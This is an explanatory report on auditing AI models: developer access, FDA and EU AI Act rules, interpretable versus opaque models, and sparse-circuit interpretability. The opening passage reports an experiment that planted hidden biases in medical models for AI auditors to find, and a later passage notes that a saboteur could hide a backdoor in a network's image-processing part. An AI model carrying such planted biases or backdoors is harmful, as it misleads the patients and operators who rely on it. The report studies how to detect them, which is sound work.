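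They then planted biases in medical models. Some models favoured diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, some favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models, and a second AI scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. All three white-box tools helped to find the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the score on the age bias by 0.21. The damage to the model had no consistent effect here. One white-box tool revealed more about the bias in race-biased models with better medical knowledge, but less about the bias in gender-biased models with better conversational ability.

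The strongest pattern was that auditors who could only query a model found the bias more often when the model mentioned it more often in its step-by-step reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). This is encouraging for audits of models that write out their reasoning, but a landing detector produces no written reasoning.

None of these experiments used a vision model, so the drone maker should be careful about applying their results to one. Casper and colleagues report that white-box attacks dominate in vision, where an auditor can adjust pixels smoothly, and are harder on language models, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. So for auditing the detector, the gradients are probably more useful than tools that interpret activations, and the training records, which would show that winter photographs were missing, may be more useful than either.

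### Access without handing over the weights

Developers have reasons to refuse this access. Their weights and methods are trade secrets, a stolen copy could help a competitor, and if the model has dangerous abilities, a leak could help people misuse it. They also have an interest in less scrutiny. In 2021, while lobbying over the draft EU AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

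Their answer is to let auditors use the model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An auditor could run white-box methods through an interface. In a variation, the auditor could use a mock model and mock data to write tests freely, then send them to the developer to run on the real model and data.

Such interfaces are hard to design because an auditor can work out the weights from data that looks harmless. Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, and the auditor can see both a and the product Wa. If a has 1,000 entries, 1,000 linearly independent examples are enough to solve for every weight in W. Somebody therefore has to decide which requests to refuse, and Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over refusals so that the developer alone doesn't decide.

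Auditors can also work at the developer's premises, on its machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts can bind auditors to secrecy, as they do in finance. The remaining risk of leaks may not be unusual, since developers already trust employees with the same secrets, and those employees often leave for competitors.

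The protected hardware that can be used to verify a training run could in principle also host an audit. The developer would load the weights, the auditor would load a test program, and the processor would release only the results, with a signed record of which files it had used. Neither side would see the other's secrets. The developer would still have to ensure that the test program could not leak the weights through its results. This arrangement suits a fixed set of tests better than an open-ended investigation, in which the auditor decides what to try next after seeing the last result.

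A supplier could also show its secrets to a regulator and to nobody else. The United States is now considering this for medical devices.

### A confidential file for medical devices

On August 18, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked for comments on devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not draft guidance, proposes no policy changes, and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

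Suppose a company sells an app that tells patients how to adjust their insulin, and the app runs on another company's language model. The FDA would assess the app. In its discussion paper, quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency treats the finished device as the thing to evaluate, "not the foundation model standing alone". The legal reason is that the FDA regulates medical devices, not AI as such. There is also a good engineering reason, since the app's answers depend on its maker's instructions, the documents it looks up and the filters around it, and the same model might be safe in one product and dangerous in another.

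The evidence would depend on how far the app directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The maker would first test the app on set problems and then confirm the results in clinical conditions, a process the FDA compares to the way physicians train and qualify. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that pass marks should come from the device's design requirements, and that the FDA does not discuss how a maker should first write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

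The app's maker may know little about the model's training, its limitations or its next update. The FDA therefore asks whether model developers might voluntarily submit a Foundation Model Device Master File. It would work as follows, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026):

1. The developer sends the FDA confidential information about the model. This could include its architecture, the provenance of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients and the developer's commitments about updates.
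2. The developer authorises a device maker to refer to the file.
3. The device maker cites the file in its own application, and the FDA's reviewers read it.
4. The device maker still has to show that its own device is safe and effective, because the file does not approve the model for any medical use.

The FDA already handles other trade secrets in a similar way. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the file to the information a gel capsule maker shares with the FDA but not with the drug company that uses the capsule.

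Chemists can test a capsule for most of what matters about it, but nobody can recover a model's history by testing it. The file would give the FDA the development records that the developer chose to submit, but it wouldn't give an auditor the weights or any way to check the records against them. The FDA might also learn from the file that the model does badly on doses for children, while the company responsible for the app doesn't find out. Developers may not bother to submit a file at all, since they have "limited incentive to disclose", according to the FDA's own paper as quoted by Innolitics.

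#### When the developer changes the model

The FDA has not decided what should happen when a device's underlying model changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA permission before the change takes effect. Between these is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes certain changes in advance and, if the FDA accepts the plan, can make them without a new application. This works for changes the maker controls, but it is harder to write a plan for an update that another company has not yet designed.

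The maker also has to find out when the model has changed. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible solutions. After a change, the maker could repeat the tests it passed before approval and compare the results. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, suggested in 2024 that makers repeat a test every night in case a cloud provider had changed the model without notice. Repeated tests should expose a large change but may miss a subtle one.

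The FDA is also considering whether closer monitoring after approval could make up for more uncertainty beforehand. Innolitics strongly supports this, saying it would save companies money and give the agency more evidence. Lenz doubts it will happen, because the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. A model that someone else can change would need monitoring anyway. It is less clear that monitoring should replace tests before approval, since it finds some failures only after patients have encountered them.

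#### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the commenters disagree widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents device makers and model developers, among others. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to judge performance on specific tasks instead of general "competency", set clear criteria for risk, and develop standards with industry and standards bodies instead of on its own.

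According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. This is a fair argument against leaving the evaluation to a doctor with a patient waiting. But the insulin app has two makers, and the one that answers to the FDA may know little about the model. Supporters of audits also want a third party because even a well-equipped maker may not be impartial about its own tool.

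None of this will be settled quickly. Covington notes that the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices, in 2019, led to an action plan in 2021 and key guidance only years later.

### Disclosure under the EU's AI Act

European law already requires some disclosure to the companies that build on a model. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the company that sells the system and the company that supplies a model or other component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the seller needs to meet its legal duties. The words "technical access" could give the seller grounds to ask for more than documents. But the Act leaves the details to the two companies and protects trade secrets, so a large supplier may still decide most of the terms. Anyone who publishes a component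 under a free, open-source licence is exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content and give regulators fuller technical documents on request. Open-source developers need only publish the summary and respect copyright, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

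The duties in Article 53 began on August 2, 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 25 would apply from August 2026 to some high-risk systems and from August 2027 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for these two groups to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest.

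Neither article helps the drone maker much. The Act as adopted leaves aircraft and drones to aviation law, so Article 25 does not apply directly to the detector. The base model probably falls outside Article 53 too if it can only recognise objects, because it is then hardly general-purpose. The drone maker would have to get the same documents, and any right to an audit, through its contract with the supplier.

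### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whom the supplier selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, and a supplier who dislikes one report can hire someone else for the next. Finance has the same problem, and Casper and colleagues describe how American law deals with it. Auditors of public companies must register with an oversight board and follow common standards, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts their conflicts of interest. As of January 2024, AI audits had no widely adopted norms.

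Most people in the debate have a stake in the outcome. Three of Casper's colleagues on the 2024 paper worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit if developers had to open their models to auditors. Innolitics sells help with the tests that it wants the FDA to accept. The Chamber of Commerce wants industry to help write the standards for judging its own members' products. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and people without a stake may know too little to write workable standards. But they do suggest that separate groups should write the standard, be tested against it and judge the results.

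The FDA's paper is a step toward outside audits. According to Innolitics, it says that the experts who grade a device's answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, even if the grader is a language model. An AI grader built on the same base model as the device would hardly qualify, since it might share the mistakes it was supposed to find.

A buyer also needs to know how thorough an audit was. In January 2026, AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, proposed four "AI assurance levels" for leading developers. They range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Somewhat like safety integrity levels for industrial software, these levels could let a buyer ask for more scrutiny when a failure could do more harm.

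The level would describe the audit, not the model, so a thorough audit could still end in an unfavorable report. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to state what access they had and which methods they used. This is simpler, and any auditor could do it now. If an auditor reports only that they found no serious problems, the drone maker cannot tell whether they read the training records and used the gradients to search for failures or only tested the model on photographs for an afternoon.

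## The case for using only models people can read

Monitors, training records and audits help people manage models that nobody can follow. Supporters of readable models would rather avoid using such models. If a model's whole calculation is short enough for a person to check, its buyer doesn't have to infer its behavior from test results. The buyer also needs to know less about who trained it, because a rule added in secret would be visible in the calculation.

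The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known defender of this view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use a model that is readable from the start, rather than an opaque one with an explanation added afterwards. Most of her examples come from courts and hospitals.

### Rudin's premises

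Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A readable model (she says "interpretable") is one whose designer has restricted its form so that people can use it or check it against what they know. The right restriction depends on the field, so she gives no single definition. Her argument has five main premises:

1. For data in tables, such as ages and blood pressures, readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones.
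2. An explanation added afterwards can't match the model everywhere. If it did, it would do the same job, and nobody would need the original.
3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
4. People have to enter data into a model and combine its output with facts it lacks, and both are harder when the model is opaque.
5. Companies profit from keeping models secret and often don't pay for the mistakes.

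The second premise is partly logical, since a simplified copy has to differ from the original somewhere, but how often it differs and whether that matters are empirical questions. The other four premises are mainly empirical. As evidence for the fourth, Rudin cites COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

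She supports the first premise partly with her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Her team gained more accuracy by reading its models, noticing mistakes in the records and correcting them. This was a single project with messy tables, so it provides little evidence about photographs.

Rudin's policy proposals are milder than her paper's title. One would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require companies to report how well readable methods did on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) likewise allows black boxes where they are "absolutely necessary", but expresses doubt that they ever are.

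### What there is to read

The simplest readable model is a short list of rules. Rudin gives one that a program called CORELS learned from court records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
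4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On these records, the list made errors at similar rates to COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Anybody can read the resulting rules and object to them, for instance because they predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with a clean record. A decision tree works the same way but branches. Both are easier to read when they are short, and Rudin complains that older methods might use 200 conditions where five would do.

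An additive model can handle more facts. It has one curve for each fact about a patient, reads a score off each curve and adds the scores to a baseline β₀:

s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The risk is then 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), built such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Its baseline is −2.197, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being under 50 subtracts about 0.27, being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds 1 or more. If the fever adds exactly 1 and every other score is zero, four patients come out like this:

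| Patient | Sum | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, no fever | −2.197 − 0.27 = −2.467 | 7.8% |
| Aged 40, high fever | −2.197 − 0.27 + 1 = −1.467 | 18.7% |
| Aged 86, no fever | −2.197 + 0.35 = −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Aged 86, high fever | −2.197 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.847 | 30.0% |

A doctor can see exactly how much the fever contributed, and can change one curve without changing the others. The full model has 56 terms, ten of which cover pairs of facts, such as age together with cancer. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. A doctor can still read the few terms that matter most for one patient, but hardly anyone will check them all, so a strange curve that affects only rare patients could go unnoticed.

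Neither kind works directly on photographs, because a single pixel means nothing. Prototype networks deal with this by comparing parts of a picture with examples learned in training. A landing detector of this kind might report clear ground because a patch resembles a stored picture of mown grass. An engineer can look through the stored pictures and remove a bad one. But a neural network still calculates the resemblance, so Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) say in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that nobody can work through such a model by hand.

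A concept bottleneck network has two parts. The first estimates things that people have named in advance, such as "person", "vehicle" and "water". The second, which can be a short rule list, decides from those estimates alone. The drone maker could read the second part and test each concept separately. But the first part is as opaque as any other network, and its estimates can contain information beyond the named concepts. The difference between 0.62 and 0.64 for "water" might reflect a shadow, and the second part might learn to use that difference. Rounding each estimate to yes or no limits this but discards some information.

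This difference matters when a model is bought from a third party, because a saboteur could hardly hide a backdoor in four lines of rules but could hide one in the part of a prototype or bottleneck network that processes images.

### The asthma patients

The history of the pneumonia model explains much of the enthusiasm for readable models. In the mid-1990s, an American research project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which were strong candidates for a clinical trial.

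Another team member was training a rule-based system on the same records. It was less accurate, but it learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, a rule that anyone could question. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors said the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous alongside pneumonia that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where good treatment brought their death rate below the average.

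An ordinary accuracy test could not have exposed the problem, because the test patients came from the same records. Suppose that 11 in 100 pneumonia patients die overall, but only 6 in 100 of those with asthma, because they get intensive care. Suppose also that 20 in 100 asthma patients would die if they stayed at home. The better a model fits the records, the closer its risk estimate for asthma patients will be to 6%, which is correct for the test set. The estimate becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide whom to send home.

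The researchers knew several ways to repair the networks, such as leaving out the asthma patients, but rejected them because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they received extra care. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler additive model that uses a straight line for each fact. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but someone could correct that by changing one number.

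About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found the same asthma pattern with their additive model. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, and suspected the same cause. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no values in that range. Whoever prepared the records had entered normal heart rates as zero.

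This is good evidence that reading a model can reveal faults that testing on similar data can't. It is weaker evidence about the neural networks themselves, because the team inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern and never looked inside them. People can also miss faults in a model they can read, as the 1990s team did with the problems involving lung disease and chest pain. Correcting a fault also takes knowledge from outside the data. Setting the asthma score to zero implies that asthma adds no risk, which the doctors didn't believe, and nobody could tell from the records how many asthma patients would have died at home.

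### Explanations that don't match the model

Many engineers hope to keep the opaque model and add an explanation to each answer. A common method, LIME, fits a simple model g to the behaviour of the opaque model f around one input. It looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches f, π gives more weight to inputs close to the one in question, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The formula deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep the explanation simple.

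The copy can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that built a simple model of COMPAS whose inputs included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. But COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a copy that used race could still match COMPAS's predictions fairly well. The copy could not show how COMPAS worked, though whether COMPAS treats black defendants fairly is a separate question.

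For pictures, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds in 2018, in experiments that Cima and colleagues recount:

- They compared the maps for a trained network with those for a network whose weights were random.
- They compared the maps for a normally trained network with those for one trained on the same pictures with shuffled labels.
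- They compared the maps with the output of a simple program that finds edges.

If a map stays much the same when the weights are random, it can't reflect what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, failed these checks. Its maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, as an edge finder would. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but passing shows only that a map depends on what the network learned. The map may still explain little. Rudin gives the example of a dog picture for which the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

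Poor explanations can still catch faults. Cima and colleagues describe how LIME revealed that an image classifier relied on snow, as the one for bears and dogs did. Rudin grants that even an added explanation would have revealed that an X-ray network relied on the word "portable" printed on some images. So an explanation may help find a mistake, but a reasonable-looking explanation is poor evidence that the model has none.

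### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In an influential 2019 reply, the philosopher Alex John London accepts that an engineer should be able to explain why a bridge will stand, because engineers know the relevant causes well. Medicine is different. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium, a standard treatment for mood disorders, works. They were right to use both, because experience and trials showed that patients benefited.

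London adds that plausible explanations have done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too, and harder to test than a program. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can read it, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the more accurate model would have avoided. London thinks those who prefer simpler models need to show a benefit large enough to make up for these errors.

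He also reads the asthma case differently, arguing that the model correctly predicted who would die under standard care and that the mistake was using that prediction to decide who needed care. He thinks regulators should approve a model for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific illness, and require trials that measure patient outcomes. He warns that people may mistake a curve in a readable model for a causal effect and act on it.

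London's argument is strong against relying on readability instead of testing, but less convincing against reading a model before a trial. Aspirin's reputation comes from people who took it, whereas the pneumonia networks had only been compared with old records. The project's next step was the trial London asks for, in which asthma patients might have been sent home. Somebody has to decide that a model is safe enough to try on people, and in this case the warning came from a readable rule.

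EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, also puts performance first. In its 2024 concept paper, it says that "AI explainability is impractical" without the confidence that comes from learning assurance. Assurance comes first because there is little point in explaining the answers of a detector that nobody has shown to be reliable. EASA still calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI, and admits that its assurance process may not make the inner design of a neural network clear enough.

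That does not quite answer Rudin, who wants a different model rather than a better explanation. Cima and colleagues come closer in their report for EASA and Daedalean, a company developing flight software. They leave readable models aside because they assume that simpler models could not perform well enough for the applications they consider, such as spotting other aircraft in camera images. The assumption is plausible for that task, but they don't test it, which is what Rudin complains about. They also argue that learning assurance explains a network better than anyone can explain complex human decisions. Learning assurance gives reasons to believe that the network works, but it does not show why the network gave a particular answer.

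### Who is there to read it

More recent arguments pay closer attention to the people who use the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* concedes that added explanations are only approximate, but holds that they can still help doctors understand a system and make doctor and AI more accurate together. This claim is easier to test than whether an explanation is faithful. The legal scholars Boris Babic and I. Glenn Cohen, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, are more sceptical. They point out that the opaque function "remains the basis" for the decisions even when an explanation is added. A law that demands explanations would therefore still allow decisions based on an opaque model.

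Other ethicists have used London's reasoning to argue for readable models. A more accurate model helps patients only if doctors use it well, and doctors may ignore good advice they can't understand. A readable model with slightly lower accuracy could therefore save more lives. How often this happens has to be measured, and it probably differs between hospitals.

A 2025 review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction is similar to the one between trusted and untrusted components.

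The parcel drone's detector acts on its own, and nobody has time to read an explanation while the drone is coming down. Readability would therefore help mainly the engineers who approve the design and the investigators who examine an accident. They could get much of the benefit if only the program that chooses between landing sites were readable. That program works with distance, wind, battery charge and site size, which suit a rule list or an additive model. The part that looks for people would remain opaque, or readable only in its last step.

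If a supplier offered a detector that was easier to read but missed more people, London's objection would fully apply. The maker would have to show that reading the detector prevented more injuries than the extra misses caused.

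## How much accuracy inspectable models give up

How much accuracy an inspectable model gives up depends mainly on the type of input data. With tabular data, the loss is often too small to matter. With photographs, it has been a few percentage points in the best-known tests, and with language it is still very large.

The same difference in accuracy also matters more in some tasks than in others. If a model that predicts loan defaults drops from 72% to 71% accuracy, it makes about 4% more errors. If a detector that finds 99 people in 100 drops to 98, it misses twice as many.

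### Tables of facts

Court records have become the usual testing ground. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) compares models on about 2,000 people from Broward County, Florida, and about 250,000 from Kentucky. The models predicted six kinds of new charge, such as a drug charge, over two periods. The score was the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who was charged again than to a random person who wasn't. Guessing scores 50%. The best readable and best opaque models differed by very little:

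| | Charge within two years | Charge within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County | 0.3 to 1.7 points | 0.2 to 2.6 points |
| Kentucky | 0.7 to 0.9 points | 0.4 to 1.5 points |

However, the best readable models were not always short. One of the additive models for Kentucky adds up 28 terms based on 14 facts. The researchers also tried scoring tables that fit on a card. The one for Broward gives a person one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more earlier misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. The risk of a new charge within two years is then

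1 / (1 + e^(2 − points))

or 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% for zero to three points. In Kentucky, such scoring tables did worse than the other readable models, so some accuracy went in making the model short rather than in making it readable.

Moving a model to another place reduced accuracy much more than making it readable did. When the researchers trained models in Broward and tested them in Kentucky on predicting any new charge within two years, the opaque ones scored 5.1 to 8.6 points lower than models trained in Kentucky, and the readable ones 4.6 to 12 points lower. A buyer concerned about accuracy should probably ask where the training data came from before asking whether the model is readable.

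Other comparisons give similar results. The CORELS rule lists in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) were right 66.5% of the time on the Broward records, against 66.0% for COMPAS, a difference well within the variation between test sets. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents a single decision tree that predicts credit risk with 72.3% accuracy, about the same as deep learning or large collections of trees.

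But nobody predicts crime or debt very well, and some tables contain clearer patterns that simple methods miss. *XNNTab* (2025) scores three opaque and three readable methods on seven datasets. Its measure is macro F1, which gives every class equal weight and is 1 for a perfect model. This is how far each readable method fell short of the best opaque one:

| Readable method | Smallest shortfall | Largest shortfall |
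|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.015 | 0.616 |
| Single decision tree | 0.016 | 0.190 |
| XNNTab | None (0.001 better) | 0.064 |

Logistic regression was nearly as good as the best method on three datasets and close to useless on three others. XNNTab, the paper's own method, did well on every dataset. However, it is a neural network whose internal features people label with the help of a sparse autoencoder, so it is readable in a weaker sense than a decision tree.

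#### The newest benchmarks

The largest recent test is in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), which ran an additive model with pairwise terms on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. The model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and seventh of 32 at classifying cases, both with two classes and with more. That is good for a model people can plot, although ranks don't measure how much less accurate it was than the top method.

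Such a model also takes a lot of reading, since with 20 facts it can have 20 curves and 190 surfaces, one surface for each pair. Koike (2026) writes in *BAM* that the surfaces other methods learn are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. He restricts each surface to a single lopsided bell shape. On six benchmarks, the restricted models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

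An additive model built from curves and pairwise surfaces can't capture an effect that depends on three or more facts in combination. Suppose an alarm should sound when an odd number of three switches are on, and every combination is equally common. Knowing the positions of one or two switches tells you nothing about whether the alarm should sound, so the best-fitting additive model gives every case a 50% chance. A small decision tree gets every case right. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) acknowledges that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by such interactions, but finds them competitive on tabular data in general, particularly small datasets.

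Dimitriadis and colleagues also found a possible advantage for readable models. They cut a connected region out of each dataset (as if hospital records had no patients between 50 and 60), trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading method that combines many decision trees, on 18 of 22 datasets. The average advantage was 0.25 in R², the usual measure of how much variation a model explains, but two datasets account for most of it. The median was about 0.12.

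This is consistent with the poor results in Kentucky. In the new test, the relationship between facts and outcome stays the same and the model only has to fill a gap, which smooth curves do well. Between Florida and Kentucky, the relationship changes. For example, the risk of a new charge peaks at different ages, so a smooth curve learned in one state is wrong in the other.

### Why there is often a simple model among the good ones

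The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often predict equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the collection of models that are nearly as good as the best one. In the notation of *Can we Agree?* (2023), it contains every model f in a class F for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

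where L is the loss on the training data, f* is the best model and ε is the extra loss somebody is willing to accept.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses this idea to predict when a readable model will be accurate. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Think of each possible model as a point, with models that give similar answers close together.
2. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ of it.
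3. Then any ball of radius δ that lies inside the Rashomon set must contain a simple model.
4. The larger the set, the more separate balls fit inside it, and so the more simple models are nearly as good as the best.

Developers can judge whether a simple, accurate model is likely to exist before they find one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb, which is to try several very different methods. If they all score about the same, the set of models with similar accuracy is probably large, and it is worth looking for a readable one.

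Noise enlarges the set of models that are about equally accurate, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). Suppose 100 defendants have the same age and the same record, and 60 of them are arrested again. A model given only those facts can't be right about more than 60 of them, however complicated it is. When outcomes are this noisy, fine distinctions in the data are mostly accidental, and a model that ignores them loses little accuracy. This explains why readable models do so well at predicting crime and credit risk.

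The argument depends mostly on its second step, which fails for photographs. No short list of rules about pixels gives nearly the same answers as a good detector. A sharp daylight photograph also contains little noise of the relevant kind, because almost anybody can see whether there is a person in it. The theory, much of which Rudin and her collaborators developed, supports her claim about tables but gives no reason to extend that claim to raw images.

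Finding the whole set of about equally accurate models is computationally intractable in general, so someone who fails to find an accurate readable model can't conclude that there isn't one. The models in the set also perform similarly only on data like the training data. Two of them may rely on different facts and give very different predictions for patients or places that the data left out. That is a good reason to choose a model people can check, but equal test scores don't make the readable model equally safe everywhere.

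### Photographs

Networks built to be partly readable lose a little accuracy on photographs. Chen and colleagues, who introduced prototype networks in 2019, tested them on pictures of 200 bird species. The prototype networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they were built from, and a few were slightly more accurate. In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on the same birds. Their best version identified about 80% of the pictures correctly, against 82.5% for an ordinary network. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck network made slightly smaller errors than the ordinary one.

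Bottlenecks may do well on X-rays because doctors already grade knees by a few named features, such as bone spurs. A landing detector has no such list. One of its concepts would have to be "person", and recognising a person is the hard part.

The drone maker can't use these results to estimate how many more people a readable detector would miss, because a loss of two or three points from 82% accuracy might be much larger or smaller from 99%. Accepting the loss would also make only part of the detector readable, since the part that processes the image remains opaque.

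### Language

Language models are the hardest case. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt at OpenAI to build readable ones from the start. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so people can more easily follow what it does.

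To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while the rest still did the task well, replacing each removed part's activity with its average. They called what was left a circuit and counted its connections.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Early in the network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark and another records which kind it is. A later part locates the mark and copies its kind to the end of the input. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

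Gao and colleagues then plotted circuit size against capability, meaning how well a model predicts the next piece of code. When they kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits got smaller but the predictions got worse. When they made the model larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, the circuits got smaller and the predictions improved. A model can therefore become more readable without losing capability, but this takes more computing. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run.

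Reading one circuit also exposed a fault. The model determined how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. It did, and very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Engineers would like inspection to find such faults in safety components, but interpreting each of three circuits here took about a day of a researcher's work, and the researchers had picked those circuits because they looked simple.

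The method has not yet been scaled to models that are useful in practice. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also used small models, including a sparse one trained on code and, for comparison, an ordinary one with 70 million weights.

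An alternative is to keep using the ordinary model and interpret it through a sparse one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate the activity of each into that of the other. When they changed a readable unit in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model's output shifted in the expected direction. This approach would not reduce accuracy, because the ordinary model would still produce the outputs. But the results are preliminary, and the sparse model may not match the ordinary one faithfully, just as an added explanation may not.

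### Proving what a network will do

Engineers can also inspect a network without reading it, by using formal verification to prove mathematically that it never does a particular thing. The proof covers every input in a stated range, not just the ones somebody tested.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have trained 45 small networks to give its advice. Each one takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The lowest score wins. One property the networks should have is that, if the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards you at high speed, the advice is never "clear of conflict". A verification tool checks this as follows:

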